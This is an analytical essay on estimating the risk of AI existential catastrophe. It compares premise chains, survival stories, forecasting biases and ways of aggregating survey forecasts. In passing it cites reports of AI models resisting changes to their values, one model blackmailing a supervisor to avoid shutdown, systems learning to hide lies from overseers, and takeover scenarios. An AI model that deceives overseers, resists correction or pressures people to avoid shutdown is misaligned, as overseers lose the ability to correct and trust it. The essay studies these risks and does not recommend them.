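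The same evidence about how AI systems behave can make one premise more likely and another less likely. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a relatively weak system tries to lie to people, escape a contained environment or gain unauthorized access. Such cases suggest that safe systems are hard to build, which supports the third premise. They also alert developers before more dangerous systems exist, which counts against the fourth. Growiec and Prettner mention a possible example, a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values.

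Carlsmith doubts that warning shots will be enough. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. Warning shots could become rarer because developers had solved the problem or because their systems had learned to hide it, and a forecaster would need other evidence to tell which.

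### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters should avoid this kind of multiplication altogether. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on his argument, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and therefore at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

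Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance. His mistake, according to Arbital, was probably that he judged the later stages as they looked to him in August, without really supposing that Trump had already won the earlier ones. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, and an even chance that he was a very weak one, with a 10% chance at every stage. Each stage, judged alone, then has a probability of 50%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but the correct probability of passing all six is

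0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

Each success is evidence that Trump is strong. After four successes he is nearly certain to be strong, and his chance of passing the last two steps is about 81%. A forecaster who knows the chain rule can still make this mistake, because it is hard to imagine how surprised she would be if the earlier steps had actually happened.

A second source of error is that people avoid probabilities near 1. Six steps at 70% each give 0.7⁶, or about 12%, while six at 90% give about 53%. Somebody who says 70% when the evidence supports 90%, perhaps because she has read that most people are overconfident, gets less than a quarter of the correct answer. Adding steps makes the error worse. If she splits each of the six steps into two and gives all twelve 90%, the total falls from 53% to 28%, although she has learned nothing new. This gives a sceptic who wants a low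 answer a reason to keep splitting steps.

Forecasters also leave out other routes to the same result, so a list of steps that looks complete may include one that isn't necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party's convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one.

Yudkowsky concludes that the method is "doomed". Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky criticized, disagrees. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he defends a chain of probabilities he had used to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he knew of no alternative route that would add much to the total. He accepts that nobody can fully imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed, but points out that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage of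 a purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But businesses can measure each share and soon find out how many people bought the product, while forecasters of AI catastrophe can do neither. Kaufman's example is good evidence that multiplying steps can work, but it doesn't show that anyone can judge the steps to AI catastrophe well.

Refusing to list the steps also has dangers. Carlsmith observes that a direct guess can hide how many things have to happen. In his exchange with Soares, he imagines a prediction that a particular person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who gave that a middling probability because the story was vivid would do better to multiply the probabilities of the steps. He thinks a good list should include, as a separate premise, whatever makes several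 steps more likely together. For AI, he suggests this might be very rapid progress or general human incompetence.

Soares suspects that the multi-step format produced Carlsmith's 5%. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, and 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith checked his answer with a three-step chain: a 65% chance that such systems become possible, a 35% chance that safe ones are then much harder to build, and a 20% chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. If the number of steps had driven his answer, using half as many should have raised the total considerably. But the check is weak, because he already knew his six-step answer and deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

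Soares himself gave Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Someone with confident views can therefore still get a high answer by multiplying steps. But Soares's answer was eight percentage points lower with six steps than with three, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

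### One route among several

Multiplying correct conditional probabilities is valid, but the product measures only one route. The whole probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by this route) + P(catastrophe by any other route).

Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound because his steps don't cover every route to catastrophe. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity, and a system without all three of his properties might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total would still exclude futures in which people use AI to ruin humanity's prospects, and futures in which AI systems with bad goals ruin them without seeking power.

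Soares's deeper complaint is that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on many things all going wrong, when survival may depend on many things all going right. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but in that version humanity is safe if any one of the premises is false, so middling probabilities make survival look almost certain. Six independent chances of survival at 50% each, for example, give a 63/64 probability of survival. Soares instead supposes that, to reach 2070 alive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If someone gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, each conditional on the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Soares chose these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to show that an outcome tends to look less likely when it is given a longer list of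 requirements.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For example, timelines could be short but the problem easy, or a mediocre research community might solve it anyway. Suppose a forecaster accepts the three figures, thinks survival is certain if all three conditions hold, and puts the total risk at 5%. On her figures, there is a 77.5% chance that at least one condition fails, and all of the 5% risk must come from those cases. She must therefore believe that humanity survives about 94% of the time when at least one condition fails. If that seems far too high to her, she should raise her 5% or change the list. If it seems right, then the conditions are helpful but far from necessary, and the 22.5% chance that all three hold is not an estimate of the chance of survival.

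So neither way of writing the argument can settle whether the risk is "disjunctive", with many routes to disaster, because that is a question about the world. Carlsmith thinks nearly every plausible story of AI systems seizing power includes most of his premises, and he doubts that the exceptions account for close to half the risk. Soares expects his own total to rise above 77% once he allows for such exceptions.

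The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's argument, objects that it concentrates on how humanity avoids a catastrophe and neglects how humanity reaches a safe state. He compares the problem to a board game, in which players look for positions that make winning very likely. For AI, such a position might be one where the main developers have slowed down and trustworthy systems can stop anyone who builds a dangerous one. He thinks readers of Carlsmith's premises picture one system, or a few, trying to defeat humanity, and forget that everyone able to build such a system has to be prevented from causing a disaster.

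The number of developers can greatly affect the risk. If each of 20 developers had an independent 3% chance of losing control of a system that could defeat humanity, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A reader who pictures a single developer could put the risk at 3% and overlook the other 19. Correct probabilities for the fourth and fifth premises would already account for all 20, so Lifland's point is that people misjudge the premises, which doesn't challenge multiplying them. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he estimates a 35–40% chance, roughly, of an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

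Carlsmith answered that the chance of reaching a good future depends on many things he had not tried to assess, including misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. That is a fair defence of his narrower question, but the two questions can have very different answers. A forecaster might give 5% to catastrophe by 2070 and 40% to a secure state by then. In the remaining 55% of cases, humanity would reach 2070 alive but still in danger, and a chain that ends in 2070 counts those cases as survival.

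### Equal totals, different policies

Growiec and Prettner use a shorter chain with two routes to disaster. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period, p₂ the probability that it then takes over the main decisions in society, and p₃ the probability that its goals are then misaligned, or incompatible with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the probability that it is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct those goals when they turn out to be mistaken. The total is

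p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first product covers AI that takes over with bad goals. The second covers AI that starts well and goes wrong later, perhaps because rapid growth has unforeseen side effects. The formula assumes that both routes end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover.

The two economists knew of no expert estimates of the four steps, so they made up sets of values to illustrate some well-known views. Three of these sets give totals between 15% and 20%. The table also shows what each set implies about the futures without doom.

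| | Every step at 50% | AI certain, takeover unlikely | AI certain, takeover likely, goals probably good |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative AI, no takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Takeover by AI that stays beneficial | 6.3% | 10.5% | 64.8% |
| Doom | 18.8% | 19.5% | 15.2% |

Growiec and Prettner point out that these futures differ in economic growth and human welfare, even where the risk is nearly the same. They expect moderate growth without transformative AI, faster growth if it arrives and people stay in charge, and explosive growth only after AI takes over.

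The best way to reduce the risk differs too. In the middle column, making AI certain to correct its goals would cut the probability of doom from 19.5% to 9%, while making its initial goals perfect would cut it only to 15%. With every step at 50%, either achievement would cut it to 12.5%. Preventing AI from taking over would eliminate doom in all three columns, because the formula includes no other route to it. It would also eliminate the chance of a beneficial takeover and the growth that comes with it, which is 6.3% in the first column and 64.8% in the last. Somebody with the views in the last column could reasonably oppose a measure that somebody with the views in the first would welcome, even though their estimates of doom are only a few points apart.

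They might also disagree about whether to call a beneficial takeover a success. Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, so people would never regain control over their own future. If that loss is an existential catastrophe even when the takeover is beneficial, the risk in each column is p₁p₂, which gives 25%, 30% and 80%. The last column then goes from the safest to the most dangerous.

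A measure that makes one route to catastrophe less likely can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties could keep them away from reckless users, but it could also concentrate power. Two people who both put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% could therefore disagree about the restriction. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from careless developers has a reason to support it, while someone who thinks most of it comes from a small group using AI to rule everyone else has a reason to oppose it.

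## Listing the ways humanity could survive

Carlsmith's premises describe what would have to happen for AI to ruin humanity's future. A forecaster could instead list the ways humanity might survive and work out the chance that all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues developed this method in *AI Survival Stories* and hope it will shift the burden of proof. Anyone confident that humanity will survive must have some idea of how, and that idea may be just as speculative as the stories of destruction that are easy to dismiss.

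### Four stories and one multiplication

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a scenario in which one of these premises turns out to be false. The paper describes four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
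- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any extremely powerful system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

None of these ways to survive is easy to achieve over the few thousand years the paper considers. A technical plateau has to prevent more than superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be dangerous enough to destroy humanity. Every country that could profit from breaking a ban would have to agree to it. Alignment could fail because AI systems and people want the same resources, or because people try to control systems that have goals of their own. Oversight has to become more reliable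 as AI becomes more powerful, but there may be limits to how reliable it can get.

The forecaster judges each story on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed. Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories in order, the chain rule gives

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, so AI destroys it only if all four land tails. Their paper works through the estimates of five imaginary forecasters. Each of the four stories has a column giving its chance of success if the earlier ones fail.

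| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The alignment fan's probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The paper mistakenly says that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction, since the pessimist gives each of the four stories nine times the optimist's chance of failing, and 9⁴ = 6,561. Their probabilities of survival are 34.39% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist, which differ by a factor of only 2.9. The paper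 also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives every story between a 5% and a 25% chance of succeeding, and puts the resulting risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, or 0.75⁴.

Although the method lists ways to survive, it multiplies probabilities as Carlsmith's does, so Soares's complaint that middling probabilities produce a low estimate of the risk applies here too. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80% likely must also think alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working without one to keep the risk below 5%. Whether that much confidence is justified depends on the evidence about alignment and oversight.

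It is also hard to account for all the ways a story could have failed. "There is no cultural plateau" covers worlds in which nobody tried to ban AI research and worlds in which people tried and failed. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a reply to the paper, describes how a failed attempt could do harm. In its example, an AI accident frightens governments, and funding for AI research dries up. Extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly because AI systems improve themselves, and by then oversight methods are out of date. The new systems may also see humanity as a threat because it tried to prevent their existence. A forecaster who gives oversight a 50% chance of success while picturing today's laboratories has left these worlds out.

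Success in one survival story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody feels the need to ban further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

### Bounds on the answer

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list leaves out some ways to survive. Many superhuman AI systems might keep each other in check, even if some or all of them have goals that conflict with humanity's. None could take over alone, and they might find it difficult to cooperate. Dung thinks this may resemble why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Nobody is powerful enough to do it alone, and large groups that wanted to would have trouble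 organising.

Leaving out a way humanity could survive makes the estimate of destruction too high. Carlsmith's estimate may be too low, because he may have missed routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore proposes treating a list of survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and a list of destruction stories as a lower bound. If a forecaster's lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. For example, someone who gives each survival story 90% gets an upper bound of 0.01%. If she also accepts Carlsmith's original figures, and means the same thing by catastrophe in both calculations, she gets a lower bound of about 5%, so she has to revise at least one set of numbers. This is true even though the two calculations cover different periods, because a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within the next few thousand years.

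Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, and they are willing to add a world of many AI systems as a fifth story. If the moderate optimist gave this story a 30% chance of success after the other four had failed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 4.4%. They suggest judging its prospects by the track record of existing methods for using weaker AI systems to control stronger ones. But they find it hard to say whether many superintelligent systems would be safer than one. Aligned systems might bargain with misaligned ones and secure a share of the world's resources for humanity, but the systems might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be more capable.

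Cappelen and colleagues doubt that leaving some survival stories off their list makes much difference. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not: illness, a better party, a babysitter who cancels. The list omits some reasons, but it would be surprising if he stayed away for one of them. This is true of parties because people have been to many and know why guests don't turn up. Nobody has comparable experience of civilisations that survived the arrival of powerful AI, so the analogy gives little reason to think the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

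Dung's proposal works only if two further conditions hold. The first is that the probabilities on the list are right. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this when they call the party method reliable "assuming you've correctly estimated each individual risk". Suppose the evidence supports the alignment fan's figures, including 50% for alignment, but a more hopeful forecaster gives alignment 90%. Her total risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 4.3%. She calls this an upper bound, but it is a fifth of the 21.6% that the evidence supports. Likewise, overestimating the steps in a destruction story can put a supposed lower bound far above the true risk.

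People disagree widely about how likely alignment is. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues have given no good reason to rule out a high probability. Countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should pursue as much power as he can get. AI systems might similarly want some power but also want to avoid violence or defer to people. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, whereas people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also cite recent tests, including one in which Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Such tests are evidence that alignment is unsolved in current systems, but much weaker evidence about whether it will stay unsolved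 or whether a failure would be fatal. A forecaster could therefore accept all of them and still be unsure whether to give alignment 50% or 90%.

The other condition is that each story must guarantee survival. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh (2025) doubts that a plateau does. Even if AI never becomes extremely powerful, its use throughout politics, the economy and the armed forces could gradually make these systems more fragile, until a shock causes them to collapse together. She compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades, banks keep less and less cash in reserve, though none of them intends to wreck the economy. Nothing seems wrong while banks in trouble can borrow from others. Then reserves fall below a critical level, and a shock that the system would once have absorbed causes a collapse.

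Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years is powerful enough to threaten humanity, so a world with such AI has not reached a technical plateau as they define it. This preserves the logic of their argument but makes a technical plateau harder to reach, because scientific barriers would have to stop AI at a level that is safe even after centuries of use everywhere. A forecaster who gave the plateau story a 50% probability because she doubts that superintelligence is possible was estimating the probability of a less demanding condition, and should now lower her figure.

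Alternatively, she could keep the easier definition and add the risk that remains after a plateau. The moderate optimist gives a 75% chance to one plateau or the other (50%, plus half of the remaining 50%). If 4% of those worlds later suffered a slow catastrophe, the total risk would rise by 3 percentage points, from 6.25% to 9.25%. The original estimate would then be too low, even though every probability on the list was correct.

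### Equal probabilities and the catch-all

The moderate optimist's 50% for each story may look like a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about the matter, because the principle of indifference says to give possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle works well for a die, whose six faces are physically alike. But people can usually divide the possibilities in several ways, so it can give different answers to the same question. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour might give red 1/2 because the ball is either red or not, or 1/3 because it is red, blue or green.

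Grossi applies the principle to oversight. If people ever control extremely powerful AI, he argues, they will probably need other AI systems to do it, and those systems would have to be aligned. He therefore divides oversight's 50% equally between methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the methods that need it fail too, leaving oversight with only 25%. The risk becomes

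0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly a third, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of a half. He then adds methods of oversight that depend on a ban and divides the 50% into three equal parts. Two of these parts are impossible once alignment and the ban have failed, so oversight succeeds only a sixth of the time and the risk rises to about 10.4%.

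This argument isn't a good reason to raise the estimate. The moderate optimist gave oversight a 50% chance assuming that alignment and both plateaus had failed. If she took that assumption seriously, she had already excluded any method that depended on them, and Grossi excludes it a second time. But if she chose 50% only because she had no idea what to say, he has a point, because the figure then depends on how she happened to describe oversight. If she gives 50% to each of two tasks that must both succeed, detecting a dangerous system and disabling it, the risk is again 9.375%, but if she gives 50% to each of two independent methods, either of which would be enough, it is 3.125%.

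The estimate of the overall risk depends just as much on how the possibilities are divided. A forecaster who gives survival and destruction equal probabilities gets a 50% risk of destruction. If she treats the four survival stories and destruction as five equally likely possibilities, she gets 20%. If she gives each story a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, she gets 6.25%. She knows equally little in all three cases, so she can't work out how large the risk is by assigning equal probabilities. She needs a reason to put 50% in such a table just as much as she would to put 90%.

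Incomplete lists have a similar problem. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could add a catch-all item, "other survival stories", for everything the list doesn't describe. Grossi gives this item a 50% chance of success, which halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.125%. He then supposes that it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, and the risk falls to about 0.39%. He sees no sensible basis for choosing between these figures, since by definition nobody knows what the catch-all contains. People have often failed to foresee what a technology would be used for. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones.

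A catch-all for survival can only lower the risk, slightly if the forecaster gives it a low probability and almost to zero if she gives it a very high one. One with a 10% chance of success reduces the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to about 5.6%. To get below 1%, she would have to believe that something she has not described will save humanity more than 84% of the time in worlds where extremely powerful AI exists, its goals do not prevent it from destroying humanity, and people cannot reliably stop it. She may not know whether the right figure is 5% or 30%, but she can reasonably doubt that it is as high as 84%. A catch-all for missed destruction stories would raise the risk, and its probability is just as hard to estimate.

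A forecaster can avoid an explicit catch-all by asking only yes-or-no questions, as Growiec and Prettner do. Transformative AI either arrives or doesn't, then either takes over or doesn't, and so on. Every possible future therefore belongs to some branch of their tree. Dung argues that covering every future is not enough, because an estimate for a branch reflects only the scenarios the forecaster thought about. If she never considered rival AI systems keeping each other in check, her estimate for "no takeover" will be too low, even though that branch includes this scenario. Examining more scenarios in detail would help, but experiments show that the way people list and describe scenarios can change their estimates.

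### Lists and vivid details

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) describes an experiment in which one group of people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Their average answer was 58%. Another group estimated the likelihood of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, made the event seem more likely.

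Tversky and Koehler explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions rather than events. Each description has some support, or strength of evidence in the person's mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Describing an outcome in more detail raises its support, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them easier to picture. Suppose a forecaster's support is 2 for "AI destroys humanity" and 8 for "humanity survives", so she estimates the risk at 2/10, or 20%. If a list of survival stories raised her support for survival to 10, her estimate would fall to 2/12, or about 17%. If she instead read a list of ways AI could destroy humanity, and her support for that outcome rose from 2 to 4, her estimate would rise to 4/12, or about 33%.

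This effect works against the bounds that Dung proposes. Leaving out survival stories makes a forecaster's estimate of destruction too high, but describing the ones she includes in detail may make it too low. Similarly, a long list of ways humanity could be destroyed can make a supposed lower bound too high. She also can't assume that unpacking brings an estimate closer to the truth. It improved people's estimates of the share of deaths from natural causes, which is more than nine-tenths in the United States. But people already greatly overestimated the share of unnatural deaths, and unpacking those into accidents, murders and other causes would tend to make the error worse.

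The number of items on the list also affects the probabilities people give them. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for whatever events the questioner lists, an effect called partition dependence. The paper suggests that people start by giving every item the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several earlier experiments on the effect with 603 American participants. One asked about the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Some wordings encourage people to think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, which suggests 1/2. Others encourage them to compare seven days, which suggests 1/7. According to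 Peer Community In, a service that reviewed the study, the effect appeared in most of the scenarios tested but was weaker than in the original experiments.

Even a moderate bias of this kind could greatly change an estimate of AI risk. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 5%, but the bias moves her answer a quarter of the way towards the figure she would give if every item on the list were equally likely.

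| What the questioner lists | Equal shares would give destruction | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival; destruction | 50% | 16% |
| Four survival stories; destruction | 20% | 9% |
| Survival; four destruction stories | 80% | 24% |

The size of the bias is invented, but its direction follows from Fox and Clemen's result. Asking about the survival stories one at a time may not avoid the problem, because each question then has two possible answers, which can pull estimates towards 50%. If a forecaster's estimates for all four stories move towards 50%, her combined estimate will move towards 6.25%, whatever her evidence.

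Detail can even make people rank a narrow event above a broader one that contains it. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, because the conjunction "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 52 people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel (about 2,000 words). They asked 53 others how many seven-letter words would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second count can't be lower than the first. But words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of, and the median estimates were 13.4 in the first group and 4.7 in the second.

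Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in judgements about people. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked participants to rank statements about her by probability. Participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", because the feminist detail fits her description. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about Bill, whose description suggests an accountant. The participants were students with no training in statistics, students with some, and doctoral students in decision science. In all 12 comparisons, the average ranking put the combined statement above the less likely of its two parts.

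Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The invasion supplied a believable cause for the suspension, so the two events together seemed over three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though they can't both happen unless the suspension does.

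Adding detail to a survival story can make it sound more plausible without making it more probable. A ban on advanced AI research lasting thousands of years sounds unlikely, but it may sound more plausible if the horrified great powers impose it after an AI system causes a blackout that kills a million people. That version covers only some of the ways the ban could happen. If it reminds a forecaster of a route to a ban that she had overlooked, she should raise her probability for a ban of any kind and keep the probability for the blackout version below it. The same applies to vivid accounts of AI destroying humanity.

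## Uncertain inputs and faulty models

Multiplying the probabilities of steps or survival stories requires a definite number for each one. A forecaster who writes 40% may feel that the right figure could as easily be 10% or 80%. She may also suspect that her list of steps or stories leaves something out or rests on a mistake. Doubt about the individual numbers need not change her overall estimate, but if that estimate is very low, allowing for a flaw in the argument can raise it many times over.

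### Which average counts

When a probability is a degree of belief, being unsure of it usually means being unsure of some fact that would change it. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone who draws a coin doesn't know whether its chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.1, but her probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A forecaster who thinks alignment is either easy or very hard is in a similar position.

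Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two chances vary independently, there are four equally likely combinations, with products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. If one underlying fact makes both chances high or both low, the product can only be 0.01 or 0.81.

| | Chances vary independently | Both high or both low |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.41 |
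| Median | 0.09 | Anything from 0.01 to 0.81 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.125 | 0.17 |

To find the geometric mean of odds in the first column, one converts the four products to odds, multiplies them, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability.

For a single bet, the arithmetic mean is the right average. Suppose each of the two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and there are 100 worlds for each of the four combinations. Both steps occur in about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of the 400 worlds, or 25%. A bet that wins $80 if both steps occur and loses $20 otherwise therefore gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of 12.5%, would expect to lose $7.50 and turn the bet down.

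The geometric mean also gives probabilities that don't sum to 100%. In the independent case, it gives 12.5% for both steps occurring, 12.5% for neither and 50% for exactly one, a total of 75%. The arithmetic means are 25%, 25% and 50%, which total 100%.

When the chances of the two steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Uncertainty about the inputs then doesn't change the forecast, although it lowers the median from 0.25 to 0.09. When the chances rise and fall together, the first step's success is evidence that both are high. It raises the probability of the second step from 0.5 to 0.82, so the probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 in this case is the mistake that Arbital attributes to Silver's forecast about Trump.

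### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist who also writes as "Froolow", thinks forecasters have overestimated AI risk by ignoring uncertainty about their inputs. Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* combines a version of Carlsmith's model with a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked them to assume that AGI had been invented and say how likely it was that an AI nobody controls would ever cause a catastrophe. Bates was later among the winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for new considerations about AI timelines and risk.

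When asked directly, the respondents put the probability of such a catastrophe at 23.2% on average. Multiplying their average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplying the six. The geometric mean of the odds of these forecasts corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. Just over half of the forecasts fall below 3%, and about 5% of them put the risk at 50% or more. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

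Low answers dominate the product because high ones cannot cancel them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% would not raise that total. Bates took the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of aliens when plausible estimates imply many civilisations.

The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 forecasts is 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Readers of the essay argued that this is the number to bet on, for the reason given above. One of them pointed out that multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six steps should give almost the same result without a simulation, and Bates got 9.74% this way. The 18.7% figure is higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. This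 raises the average for steps that most people consider likely, but lowers it for the product of all six. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from applying the geometric mean of odds at a different stage of the calculation.

Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, though only weakly preferred, and that the distribution matters more than any single average. That is a fair defence of showing the distribution, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails because the mean there is a number of civilisations, not the probability that we are alone. If God tossed a coin and made either ten billion other civilisations or none, the average number would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that humanity is alone. For AI, we want the probability of a catastrophe,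 which is the mean of the possible chances.

### Correlated answers and disagreement

Picking each step's answer from a random respondent treats the answers as unrelated. A reader of the essay imagined two people, Aida, who gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps together puts the risk at one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, so anyone who thinks each of them equally likely to be right should put it at 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives a mean of only 2.6%, because nearly every forecast assembled this way includes some of Aida's low numbers. This method gives both people equal weight at every step, but few people would still do so on the fourth step if Bjorn turned out to be right about the first three.

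Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, but doubted that the correlations were large enough to overturn the result. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, mostly around the difficulty of alignment, but merging some of the steps did not change the general pattern. Another reader suggested a more direct test: multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The arithmetic mean of those products was about 17.3%, compared with roughly 9.6% for the mixed forecasts, and the geometric mean was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. The comparison is imperfect because some respondents had skipped questions. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more. But keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the arithmetic mean, a larger change than many arguments about AI would justify.

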